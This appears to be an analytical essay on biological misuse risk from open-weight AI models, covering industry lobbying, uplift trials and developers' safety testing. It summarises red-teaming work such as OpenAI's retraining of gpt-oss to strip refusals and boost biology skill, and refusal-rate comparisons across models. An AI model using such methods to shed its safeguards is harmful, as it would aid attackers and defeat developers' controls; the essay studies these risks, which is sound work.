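This was probably not an attempt to hide the subject. Bellingcat's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) found that advertisements from both camps often didn't mention AI at all, and Public First had good reason to bring up dangerous models if voters cared about them. Democrats who attacked the technology industry also usually chose other subjects. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026), an advocacy group's study of 136 races, found that the most common themes were data centres, the cost of living and political corruption. Campaigns test their messages on voters, and messages about electricity bills evidently worked better than messages about pathogens.

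Jesse Hunt, a strategist for the fund Leading the Future, asked Wright "How doomer do we get here" and warned that policymakers might "fall prey to fringe ideology". Hunt didn't mention biology, and may have meant only the belief that AI will wipe out humanity. But the RAISE Act, which had made Bores a target, lists biological weapons among the harms it is meant to prevent. If he also meant the fear of such weapons, he was dismissing as fringe a concern that had already led OpenAI, the company of one of the fund's largest donors, to strengthen its own safeguards.

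### The open letter of July 2026

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter signed by companies and published by Nvidia on 24 July 2026, is more carefully worded and mostly about economics. It argues that open models save money, keep customers from depending on one supplier and stop a few companies from controlling AI. It then concedes that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of released weights and altered copies are difficult to trace.

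Calling the risks distinct was a concession. Three days later, in a blog post that Axios quotes, Nvidia wrote that the risks of open models being misused "are not unique to open systems". Both statements can be true, because people misuse closed models too, but only an open release is irreversible.

The signatories responded to these risks by arguing that if attackers use advanced AI, cyber defenders need models of comparable strength to find weaknesses and respond to threats. They also asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They did not mention biology or weapons of any kind.

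Their argument is fairly good for software. Attackers and defenders study the same code, so a defender with an equally capable model has a fair chance of finding a flaw first. Programmers can write a fix, test it easily on copies of the program and send it to millions of machines within days, removing the flaw from every machine that receives it.

Even so, risk can rise when attackers and defenders have the same access to AI. a16z went too far in its roadmap when it wrote that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in hacking because it strengthens both sides. If ten groups attack a power company every year and each has a 10% chance of success, one attack succeeds a year on average. If AI then enables a hundred groups to try, while better defences cut each group's chance to 5%, the average rises to five. The firm itself expected AI to let more people carry out sophisticated attacks.

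Pathogens are much harder to defend against. Knowing how someone might make a virus doesn't produce a vaccine against it, and the human body can't be updated like software. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December. The company needed most of those eleven months for trials and manufacturing, while the disease spread. A better AI model could have saved at most a few days of design work, though it might shorten some of the later steps.

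A defender against hackers can also fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, but a vaccine maker would have to guess which of a vast number of possible pathogens an attacker might choose. Better ventilation, masks and screening of synthetic DNA orders would help against many of them, but defenders don't need open weights for most of this work. Open models have some value in biology because closed models may refuse a vaccine researcher's legitimate questions, much as they refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on it. That benefit has to be weighed against the help the same model would give an attacker, and the signatories didn't attempt the comparison.

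One innocent explanation for the omission is that people writing to Washington that week had China and hacking in mind. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of building it by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open models, and Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes the letter as an effort to prevent such restrictions. In the same month, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

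This explains the emphasis better than the complete silence on biological misuse. The signatories made a general case that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security" and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" of any kind, so they weren't writing only about Chinese models or hacking. Biological misuse was a familiar objection to open weights by then, but the signatories instead answered the objection for which they had the best reply. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised biological misuse in a reply three days later.

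That is selective, but much less serious than calling the danger non-existent. They stated no falsehood about biology and admitted that open release carries risks. Still, a legislator who read only this letter would think that defenders with open models could handle those risks. That may be true of hacking, but it is much less likely to be true of an engineered virus.

### Who signed

The list of signatories to Nvidia's letter is a rough test of Axios' suggestion that a company's business helps predict its position on open weights. Twenty-five organisations signed at first, and by 3 August the list had grown to more than 270.

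| Organisation | Likely effect of restrictions on open weights | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Probably fewer chip sales | At launch |
| a16z, Y Combinator | Higher costs for their start-ups | At launch |
| Meta, Mistral | Limits on their own releases | At launch |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | Loss of their main product | Later |
| Google | Less competition for its closed models, but less to host for customers | Later |
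| OpenAI | Less competition for its closed models | Later |
| Anthropic | Less competition for its closed models | No |

Nvidia, a16z and the hosting companies did what their interests would suggest. Anthropic did too, although its stated worries about misuse would also explain its refusal to sign the letter. Google and OpenAI are harder to explain. When the letter appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named them and Anthropic as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown, but Google and OpenAI signed within days.

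Google's signature is easier to explain than OpenAI's, because Google also hosts open models for customers. The letter's signatories defended distillation as a "widely used technique", though closed laboratories have the most to lose when competitors train on their models' output. They also called unlawful copying a legitimate concern, which may have made the passage easier for OpenAI to accept.

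A company's business predicted whether it signed early better than whether it signed at all, partly because signing required little of companies. Once most of the industry had joined, a company that stayed out risked looking hostile to its customers, and OpenAI was preparing to go public. The list leaves out companies that declined or that nobody asked, so it can't show how often business and position match across the industry.

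The letter's 270 signatures also don't show what the signatories think about biological risk, because signing it didn't require a position on pathogens. Spotify, Uber and DoorDash signed, presumably because they use AI models and want them to be cheap.

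## Whether the sceptical claims followed the evidence

The third part of the charge against open-weight companies and their investors is that they call the biological risk small because they stand to gain from saying so. If the evidence had convinced them instead, their view should change when the evidence does, and some people with nothing to gain should share it. Researchers have run enough uplift studies since 2023 to apply both tests, though neither can show why any one person holds the view.

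### What sceptics could cite in 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report for the non-profit research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked twelve teams of three people to plan a biological attack on paper. Four teams could use only the internet, and the other eight could also use one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each person could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight specialists in biology and security then rated how feasible the plans were on a nine-point scale.

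Teams with a model averaged 3.30 points, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. Chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.64, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 64% of the time if the models made no difference). No plan scored in the range that the specialists called satisfactory.

A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit. Judging by RAND's figures, the margin of error was about one point either way, so the models might have raised scores by as much as 0.8 points or lowered them by as much as 1.2. A large benefit, such as one that turned bad plans into workable ones, would be much harder to reconcile with the result. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning an attack was beyond the models of the time, but added that they had not measured how far beyond, and advised continued monitoring.

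One of the two models in RAND's trial refused so many questions that most of the teams using it went back to Google, so the trial partly measured safeguards that users can remove from an open-weight model. Refusals don't fully explain the results, because the other model was more forthcoming and its teams scored even lower, at 2.96. Still, because both models had safeguards, the trial is weak evidence that models without them are safe.

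OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared in the same month and described a larger trial, in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students looked for the information someone would need to create a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. A forum post that quotes the results, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, gives average accuracy gains of 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", a more cautious claim than the "no effect" in the post's title.

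The lack of significance depended on a statistical correction. Researchers who measure several outcomes often set a stricter threshold for each, because one of them may appear significant by chance. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that critics thought OpenAI's correction inappropriate, and that the results would have been significant without it. He also thought RAND had overstated its finding by concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor, when it had tested only planning. Neither RAND nor the writer of a forum post makes money from open weights, so people can overstate a null result without having a financial interest in it.

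*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) supplied the theory that defenders of open weights have used since. It sets out six steps for showing that open models add to a risk: describing the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, giving evidence of marginal risk, considering how easily new defences could deal with it, and stating the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. The biology study described a threat but offered no evidence that open models made it worse than the internet already had.

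Kapoor and colleagues said only that the biology study was insufficient on its own, not that it was wrong. Open models did not always pass their test. When they applied it to non-consensual sexual images of real people, they found that open models added considerable risk and that defences would be hard to build. On biology, they cited the RAND and OpenAI trials in a footnote and suggested that information might not be an attacker's main obstacle.

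By the end of the year, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) were able to review four trials of language models in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and stressed that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. But they drew a stronger conclusion from the trials than the evidence supported. They listed small samples among the weaknesses of this research, yet treated its failure to find significant uplift as a sign that there was little to find. One of the four trials, by Anthropic, had reported "minor uplift" without saying whether it was significant.

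A sceptic in 2024 could therefore reasonably say that nobody had shown chatbots of the time to be much more useful to an attacker than a search engine. None of this research supported the stronger claim that the danger was imaginary.

### How Yann LeCun used the RAND study

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an interview to TIME on 26 January 2024, just after RAND's report came out. Asked about the danger of putting powerful tools in the wrong hands, he called many of the claims about it "basically complete fantasy". He said RAND had studied how much easier current systems made it for malicious people to find bioweapon recipes, "and the answer is: it doesn't". He said models repeat their public training data, "which means you can get it from Google".

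This was a fair account of the evidence that month. RAND had studied plans rather than recipes, and its failure to find an effect did not prove that there was none. But its report also said that the models' worrying answers mostly matched what was already online, which was LeCun's explanation too. He limited his claim to "current systems" and added that "future systems are a different story."

LeCun's caveat limited his position less than it seems to, however. He argued for opening up the technology as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind", and did not say that a future model might be too dangerous to publish. He could have made the same argument if RAND had found that models helped attackers a great deal. Although he based his estimate of the danger on RAND's experiment, his policy relied on a belief that defenders will stay ahead. RAND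 hadn't tested that belief, and it is less plausible for pathogens than for software.

### What the later trials found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus, using harmless materials. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

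The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who attended nearly every session.

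So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence on the main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with slight harm, no effect or more than a doubling of success, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because everyone who reaches a late step has also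 passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through.

Both sides can quote this paper, using 5.2% against 6.6% to reassure legislators or the factor of 1.42 to alarm them. Anyone who gives only one of these numbers is citing selectively. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, and staff at Anthropic and Meta were among those who advised on its design and operation, so neither side can easily dismiss it as the other's work.

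Participants with AI often got wrong answers from it and lacked the knowledge to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show how to do the physical steps. People who used the models more did not do better on the cell task. Hong and colleagues thought more skilled users might gain more and warned against treating the result as a worst case.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested models of about the same generation and found a large effect. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and did programming tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to a little over 17% with AI, somewhat more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues report that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval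 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups attempted. In one test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison. On many of the tests, the models did better alone than when novices used them.

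AI gave no advantage on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks was in finding and understanding the right source. However, mistakes in the instructions and some refusals also affected the virology task.

Trained biologists also seem to benefit. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report on the model, Anthropic described a trial in which PhD-level biologists with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, while those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own product and sells closed models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

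| Trial | Who took part | Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Plan on paper, out of 9 | 3.30 | 3.52 |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Finding information, accuracy out of 10 | Experts +0.88, students +0.25 | Baseline |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and programming | About 17% | About 5% |
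| Anthropic's 2026 system card | PhD-level biologists | Written biology tasks, out of 1 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

The trials differ too much in participants, tasks and scoring for the table to show a trend. Comparing the two novice trials of 2026 is more informative, because both used models from around mid-2025. In those trials, AI helped beginners a lot with desk-based tasks and much less, if at all, with laboratory work. That fits the old sceptical argument that practical skill is the hard part. It is less reassuring about people who already have that skill, and researchers have hardly begun to test whether AI makes experts more successful in the laboratory.

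### Which sceptical claims still hold

The claim that AI cannot get a novice through the laboratory work has held up best, since fewer than one in fifteen people in either of Hong's groups finished the core tasks. However, the claim applies to models from mid-2025. If open models trail closed ones by up to ten months, the best downloadable models caught up with those mid-2025 models by about the summer of 2026 and have since passed them. Nobody has published a trial of this size with the newer models.

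LeCun's point about Google has fared worse. Zhang's control group had the internet and plenty of time but answered about 5% of the questions correctly, even though nearly every fact a model gives may still be somewhere online. Beginners cannot use a fact if they cannot find it or recognise that it is the relevant one. Defenders of open weights who still compare a model's answers with what is on the web are making the wrong comparison, because what matters is what a person can do with each.

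In 2024, a sceptic could accurately say that no published trial with an internet comparison group had clearly shown significant uplift, provided they mentioned the dispute over OpenAI's statistics. By 2026 this claim was false for computer-based work, though it was still true of the main laboratory result.

The marginal-risk argument survives in a narrower form. None of these trials compared an open-weight model with a closed one, so none measured how much risk publishing the weights adds. One of Zhang's findings also supports the sceptics. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and most of the time they were using closed models. If closed models answer such questions, an open model of similar ability adds less risk than its critics suppose. But novices answering test questions are not openly asking for a weapon, and a closed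 developer can tighten its filters after reading the study.

### Who changed their minds

LeCun spoke about restrictions again at the 2026 VivaTech conference in Paris, after he had left Meta. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source practically illegal, and compared them with the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press. He argued that language models spread knowledge rather than create it, and that anyone who would block them as dangerous was being "a medieval obscurantist".

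His view of what the models do had barely changed since 2024, when he said they regurgitated public data, but his argument for it had changed. In 2024 he cited an experiment and limited his claim to the systems it had tested. The printing press comparison has no such limit, and no result from a biology laboratory could count against it. It also assumes that spreading existing knowledge is harmless, but the uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured may come largely from spreading it to people who could not previously use it.

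*French Tech Journal* reports nothing that LeCun said about biology, and a conference conversation is a poor place to review evidence, so it would be unfair to conclude that he had looked at the new biology trials and dismissed them. His record does suggest that his Meta salary was not the reason for his view. He argued vehemently inside the company for releasing Llama 2, and he went on defending openness after Meta had closed its best model and he had left. He now runs his own company, AMI Labs, and promotes a project to build an open foundation model, so he isn't a disinterested party. But because his opinion survived both his departure and Meta's reversal, he seems more likely to have chosen a job that suited his beliefs than to have been speaking for his employer.

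a16z and Meta did come to sound more worried, but in both cases the new evidence arrived along with a new commercial or political reason, and their words alone don't reveal which one moved them.

It is easier to judge whether people without such a stake followed the evidence. Ella Guest, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, later helped Hong and colleagues with their trial, as someone who meant the report's advice to keep watching would do. Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* in 2024. All three then contributed to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which explained why developers had added biological safeguards. That report has too many contributors to show what each of them believes, but it would have been odd to recruit sceptics who were determined to ignore unwelcome evidence.

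People who had been worried about the risk also shared results that didn't support their concerns. The person who posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers take AI risk seriously, thought it "important to boost this negative result" because they had probably shared earlier warnings in the community's newsletter. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist whose warnings Senator Wiener had cited in defence of SB 1047, published a trial in 2025 in which biologists with AI did slightly worse on a prediction task than those without, though the difference could have been due to chance.

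### Sceptics with nothing to gain

The contributor lists of the two main sceptical papers provide a rough check on whether only people with a stake in open weights reached the papers' conclusions.

| Where the contributors worked | Kapoor and colleagues | Peppin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and groups that publish, host or promote open models or software | 7 | 4 |
| Universities and research institutes | 14 | 9 |
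| Other non-profits and think tanks | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 13 |

The seven people in the first column include one at Meta and one at Hugging Face, both of which have large commercial interests in open models. The others worked at GitHub, Mozilla AI, the Open Source Initiative and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes models. The two lead writers were at Princeton and Stanford, and the acknowledgements list grants from foundations and a Stanford institute.

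Open-weight companies had a more prominent part in the second paper. Three of its contributors, including the first and last named, worked at Cohere or its research arm, and a fourth worked at Mistral. Cohere sells models to businesses and publishes the weights of some. The paper recommends that governments pay more attention to specialised biological models and less to general-purpose ones, which Cohere and Mistral sell. That advice would suit both companies, but it is also reasonable. Governor Newsom had raised a similar worry about small specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047.

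Neither paper reads like lobbying. Peppin and colleagues wrote that dismissing the possibility of AI-assisted biological harm "would be irresponsible". They also reported that OpenAI had found its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, a finding that a writer set on downplaying the risk would have left out.

Because everyone signs the same text, a joint paper can't show what its company employees would have written alone, or whether the academics would have expressed more concern without them. The two papers also don't independently confirm each other, because Bommasani and Kapoor worked on both. Affiliations don't show what people own, as the case of Fei-Fei Li illustrates. Academics who study open models also have a professional reason to want them, even if they hold no shares.

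Better evidence is that RAND and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an American government body, reached the same view with no open-weight company involved. Peppin and colleagues quote the commission's January 2024 conclusion that language models did not, at that time, significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. An informed person could therefore have held the moderate sceptical view in 2024 without a financial reason. This makes it hard to infer a motive from the view alone, and it is a stronger defence of LeCun's statement about current systems than anything in his biography could be.

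The campaign against SB 1047 followed the evidence less closely. RAND, the commission and both groups of academics limited their conclusions to existing models and expected that those conclusions might change. Anjney Midha's "non-existent" and NetChoice's "theoretical" had no such limit, although the bill was aimed at future models. Dropping the limit suited people who wanted no law, as a critique of their motives would predict. But people also drop qualifications because they are in a hurry or have read only a headline such as "no effect", and the comparison cannot show whether the omission was deliberate.

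## What open-weight developers test and publish

People with a stake in open weights have commented on biological risk in letters and interviews. Companies can also play down the risk by not testing for it, so their testing records matter as much as their statements.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million by publishing a model's weights. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and a $2 million test would show whether it is. If the test finds that the model is dangerous, the developer cancels the release and loses the $100 million. Testing therefore costs the developer $12 million on average, which is $2 million for the test plus a 10% chance of losing $100 million.

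Suppose also that a dangerous release has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that does $100 billion of damage, and that a court could make the developer pay at most $500 million of it. Testing then saves society as a whole $100 million on average, but saves the developer only $500,000. The developer would lose money by testing, even though the test costs far less than it saves society.

A bad test result also leaves a record. If the developer publishes the weights anyway and somebody misuses them, the victims' lawyers can use that record to show that the developer knew about the risk. A developer that never tested can plead ignorance, although a court might consider the failure to test careless in itself.

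In theory, competition could correct this. Developers with safe models would publish their good results, buyers would suspect those that didn't, and soon every developer would have to publish. Economists call this unravelling, and it can work for something like crash tests, because an unsafe car endangers its buyer. But a business that wants a model to sort invoices is no more exposed to a pathogen than anyone else, so a developer that publishes no biological safety results probably loses few customers.

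Closed developers have some of the same reasons not to test for biological risk, but a bad result harms them less because they can add filters and still sell the model.

### What Meta disclosed about Llama

Meta's record goes back furthest. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the company wrote that it had tested whether Llama 2 could help people produce weapons, including biological ones, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". Marginal findings are believable because Llama 2 was weak by later standards, but users could probably undo the mitigation.

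Meta ran an uplift study of Llama 3 in 2024 and described it in its technical paper on the models. Pairs of people, some with no formal training and others with a moderate amount, had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. The control pairs used only the internet, and the rest could also use Llama 3 with web search, a collection of scientific papers and programming tools. Specialists scored the plans, and Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3.

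This was a serious attempt to measure the risk, and Meta published it alongside the model's weights, which anyone could download. But six hours is short compared with the 80 that RAND had allowed each participant, and a written plan shows little about laboratory work.

In its *Frontier AI Framework*, adopted in early 2025, Meta promised to hold back any model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack until it had reduced the risk. Meta limited this promise to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so such a promise would not cover most of them, even if they had all the capabilities that worried the closed laboratories a year earlier.

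Meta published the weights of Llama 4 that April. In the model card, the document that describes a model to its users, the company wrote that it had run expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help with chemical and biological attacks, but it gave no scores.

Some scores appeared a year later, when Meta used Llama 4 Maverick as a comparison in its report on the closed model Muse Spark.

| Test (% correct) | Llama 4 Maverick | Kimi K2.5 | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 |
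|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.2 | 45.1 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 26.1 | 41.6 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Work with human pathogens | 44.9 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 63.0 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 64.7 | 79.5 | 87.3 | 77.5 |

Human experts have averaged about 22% on the virology test, so Meta had published the weights of a model that scored roughly as well as experts. The test was new in 2025, and Meta may not have had the model's score at release, but readers of the model card would have wanted a score like this.

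### Muse Spark and its open successor

Meta was much franker about Muse Spark in April 2026. It judged the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and published pages of results to explain why. One set covered 16 tasks that, without AI help, might stop someone from acquiring, producing or releasing a biological agent. On eight of them, Muse Spark earned at least half the available points, the level at which Meta counted an answer as possibly enabling.

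An open-weight model that Meta did not name reached it on nine. With so few tasks, the difference is not meaningful. Meta also used the unnamed model to grade every answer, including the model's own, which may have inflated its score. But Meta tested all the models without web access or other tools, and expected them to do better with them. So by Meta's own measure, anyone could already download a model that was close to high-risk.

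Meta therefore published its most detailed unfavourable findings about a model whose weights it was keeping private. Its incentives would lead it to do this, since a company can admit that a closed model is dangerous and still release it behind filters the same day. But Muse Spark was also far more capable than Llama 4, so Meta had more unfavourable findings to report, and by 2026 Californian law required large developers to disclose more.

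In the same report, Meta said it had not tested what someone could do by retraining the model for harmful purposes, because users had no access to the weights. That was reasonable in April. By July, Meta could not rule out that the next version was high-risk in both biology and hacking before safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). In October, it published the weights of the version after that. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the model Meta calls Muse Spark Open.

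Meta had described three kinds of protection for the original Muse Spark: refusals, systems that detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. Only the refusals can be built into the released weights. Meta gave the open version extra safety training, but *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes protections for open-weight models as still immature.

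Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 document, the company must promptly update its risk report when a change such as moving from closed to open release materially alters its earlier assessment. For Muse Spark Open, the most useful addition would be the retraining test that Meta had no need to run in April. Testing would also be useful for Muse Glimmer, the family of small open models that Meta released in August. Nolan reports that Meta trained them on the output of Muse Spark. They may not have inherited much of the larger model's biological knowledge, but only a test can show how much.

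### DeepSeek and Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation, so outsiders did their own. Meta's biology scores in the table above are part of that work. Meta also found that Kimi K2.5 refused 21% of hazardous biological requests and DeepSeek's R1 refused 13%, compared with 98% for Meta's own service.

Meta competes with both companies, and it compared its complete product, including filters, with other developers' models. Kimi K2.5 and R1 refused none of a set of virology questions that specialists thought a model should decline. Two closed models also refused few of these questions, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refusing 2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refusing 9%.

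DeepSeek's recent promise to test its models without external protections will tell outsiders little unless the company also publishes what it finds.

Moonshot opened its next model, Kimi K3, to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

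The British and American institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. The institutes may have examined biology elsewhere or kept the results secret, which governments have good reason to do with weapons research. But someone who reads in a headline that officials found Kimi K3 well behind the frontier could easily feel reassured about pathogens, and the assessment gives no grounds for that.

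### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an adversary could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier developers had mostly tested the version they were about to release, even though an attacker might use a modified version. They cite Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example.

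Wallace and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which almost eliminated refusals and left its abilities intact. They then trained it further in biology and in using the web.

OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, its closed model, after removing o3's refusals as well. The altered model did worse on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it was a point ahead. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3. It beat human experts on one set of written questions but was worse than they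 were at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The comparison with other open-weight models was less reassuring, because the altered model generally scored highest. On the SecureBio tests, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. But Wallace and colleagues had not retrained R1 or the other models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available without significantly advancing them, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

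They also reported a safeguard that seemed not to work. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved some other biological data, but the model was still about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that other teams' filters did reduce such knowledge. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and complain that model cards often omit them.

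The study has limits, most of which Wallace and colleagues list. An attacker might use more training data, build better tools or restore the material OpenAI had removed. Most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins, and nobody measured whether the altered model helped a person do anything. Even so, critics who think three to five points is too much have a figure to dispute, whereas the Llama 4 model card gave none.

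### Whether the candour was cheap

OpenAI makes most of its money from closed models, which made this study easier to commission. If the result had been alarming, OpenAI could have withheld gpt-oss and lost little revenue. It already had the staff, the training systems and many of the tests. Evidence that attackers can make open models dangerous might even have helped its main business, by strengthening the case for rules that burden its open-weight competitors more than OpenAI.

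The result also supported what OpenAI wanted to do, so publishing it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have published a result that counted against its plans. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but publishing them is a poor basis for calling OpenAI more honest than a company that has only open models to sell.

Z.ai is a better test, because open weights are central to its business. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends that before publishing a model's weights, developers always test what an attacker could get from the model by retraining it. It also argues that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Both positions would cost Z.ai money if regulators adopted them.

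Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A company can evidently depend on open weights and still be careful with them. But recommending a test is much easier than publishing a bad result from one, so how Z.ai handles a bad result will be better evidence of its sincerity.

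### When every release is "no worse than what is already out"

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by pointing to open models that already existed. But small increases in risk add up, so a series of releases that each look reasonable can together exceed a limit that everyone accepts.

Suppose specialists agree that a score of 60 on a biology test marks real danger, and the best open model scores 40. Every developer follows the rule that a new release may beat the best existing open model by no more than three points. Seven releases can then raise the best score to 61 without any developer breaking the rule.

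Measurement error makes this worse. Wallace and colleagues warn that the margins of error on some of their tests were several points wide, so a developer could easily mistake a three-point gain for no gain. Seven developers in a row could each make a gain that size and honestly report that their model was no better than the competition.

Open models have improved quickly. On the virology test in Meta's table, Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 26%, and Kimi K2.5, released nine months later, scored 42%. A developer that released a model as good as Kimi K2.5 in February 2026 could have correctly said that its own release added nothing.

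One company's restraint often achieves little if a rival will publish something similar within months. Defenders of open weights can make this point, but it supports a limit that applies to everyone. Even a delay of a few months has some value if governments use it to screen DNA orders better or stock protective equipment.

If Meta's unnamed open model already matched Muse Spark on biological tasks, publishing Muse Spark's weights would have added little risk. But Meta had just called that level of ability high-risk, so the same result also suggests that total risk was already too high.

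Developers could avoid the creeping baseline by comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date. They could also set a ceiling that no open release may pass. Because the baseline can creep, Wallace and colleagues urge developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, and Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review the accumulated risks of successive releases.

Tse and colleagues partly undo this advice elsewhere. They would require the most testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and only light measures for those well below. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model that needed thorough testing in January could qualify for light measures by December without having become any safer. This suits a developer like Z.ai, which usually releases models somewhat behind the frontier.

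### Other reasons for thin testing

Good biological testing is expensive. An uplift trial needs dozens of participants and weeks of supervision, and OpenAI's hypothetical attacker alone had a budget in the millions. Cost is a fair excuse for a small developer that skips such studies, but a much weaker one for skipping the automated questionnaires in Meta's table, because a company that can train a leading model can afford to run them.

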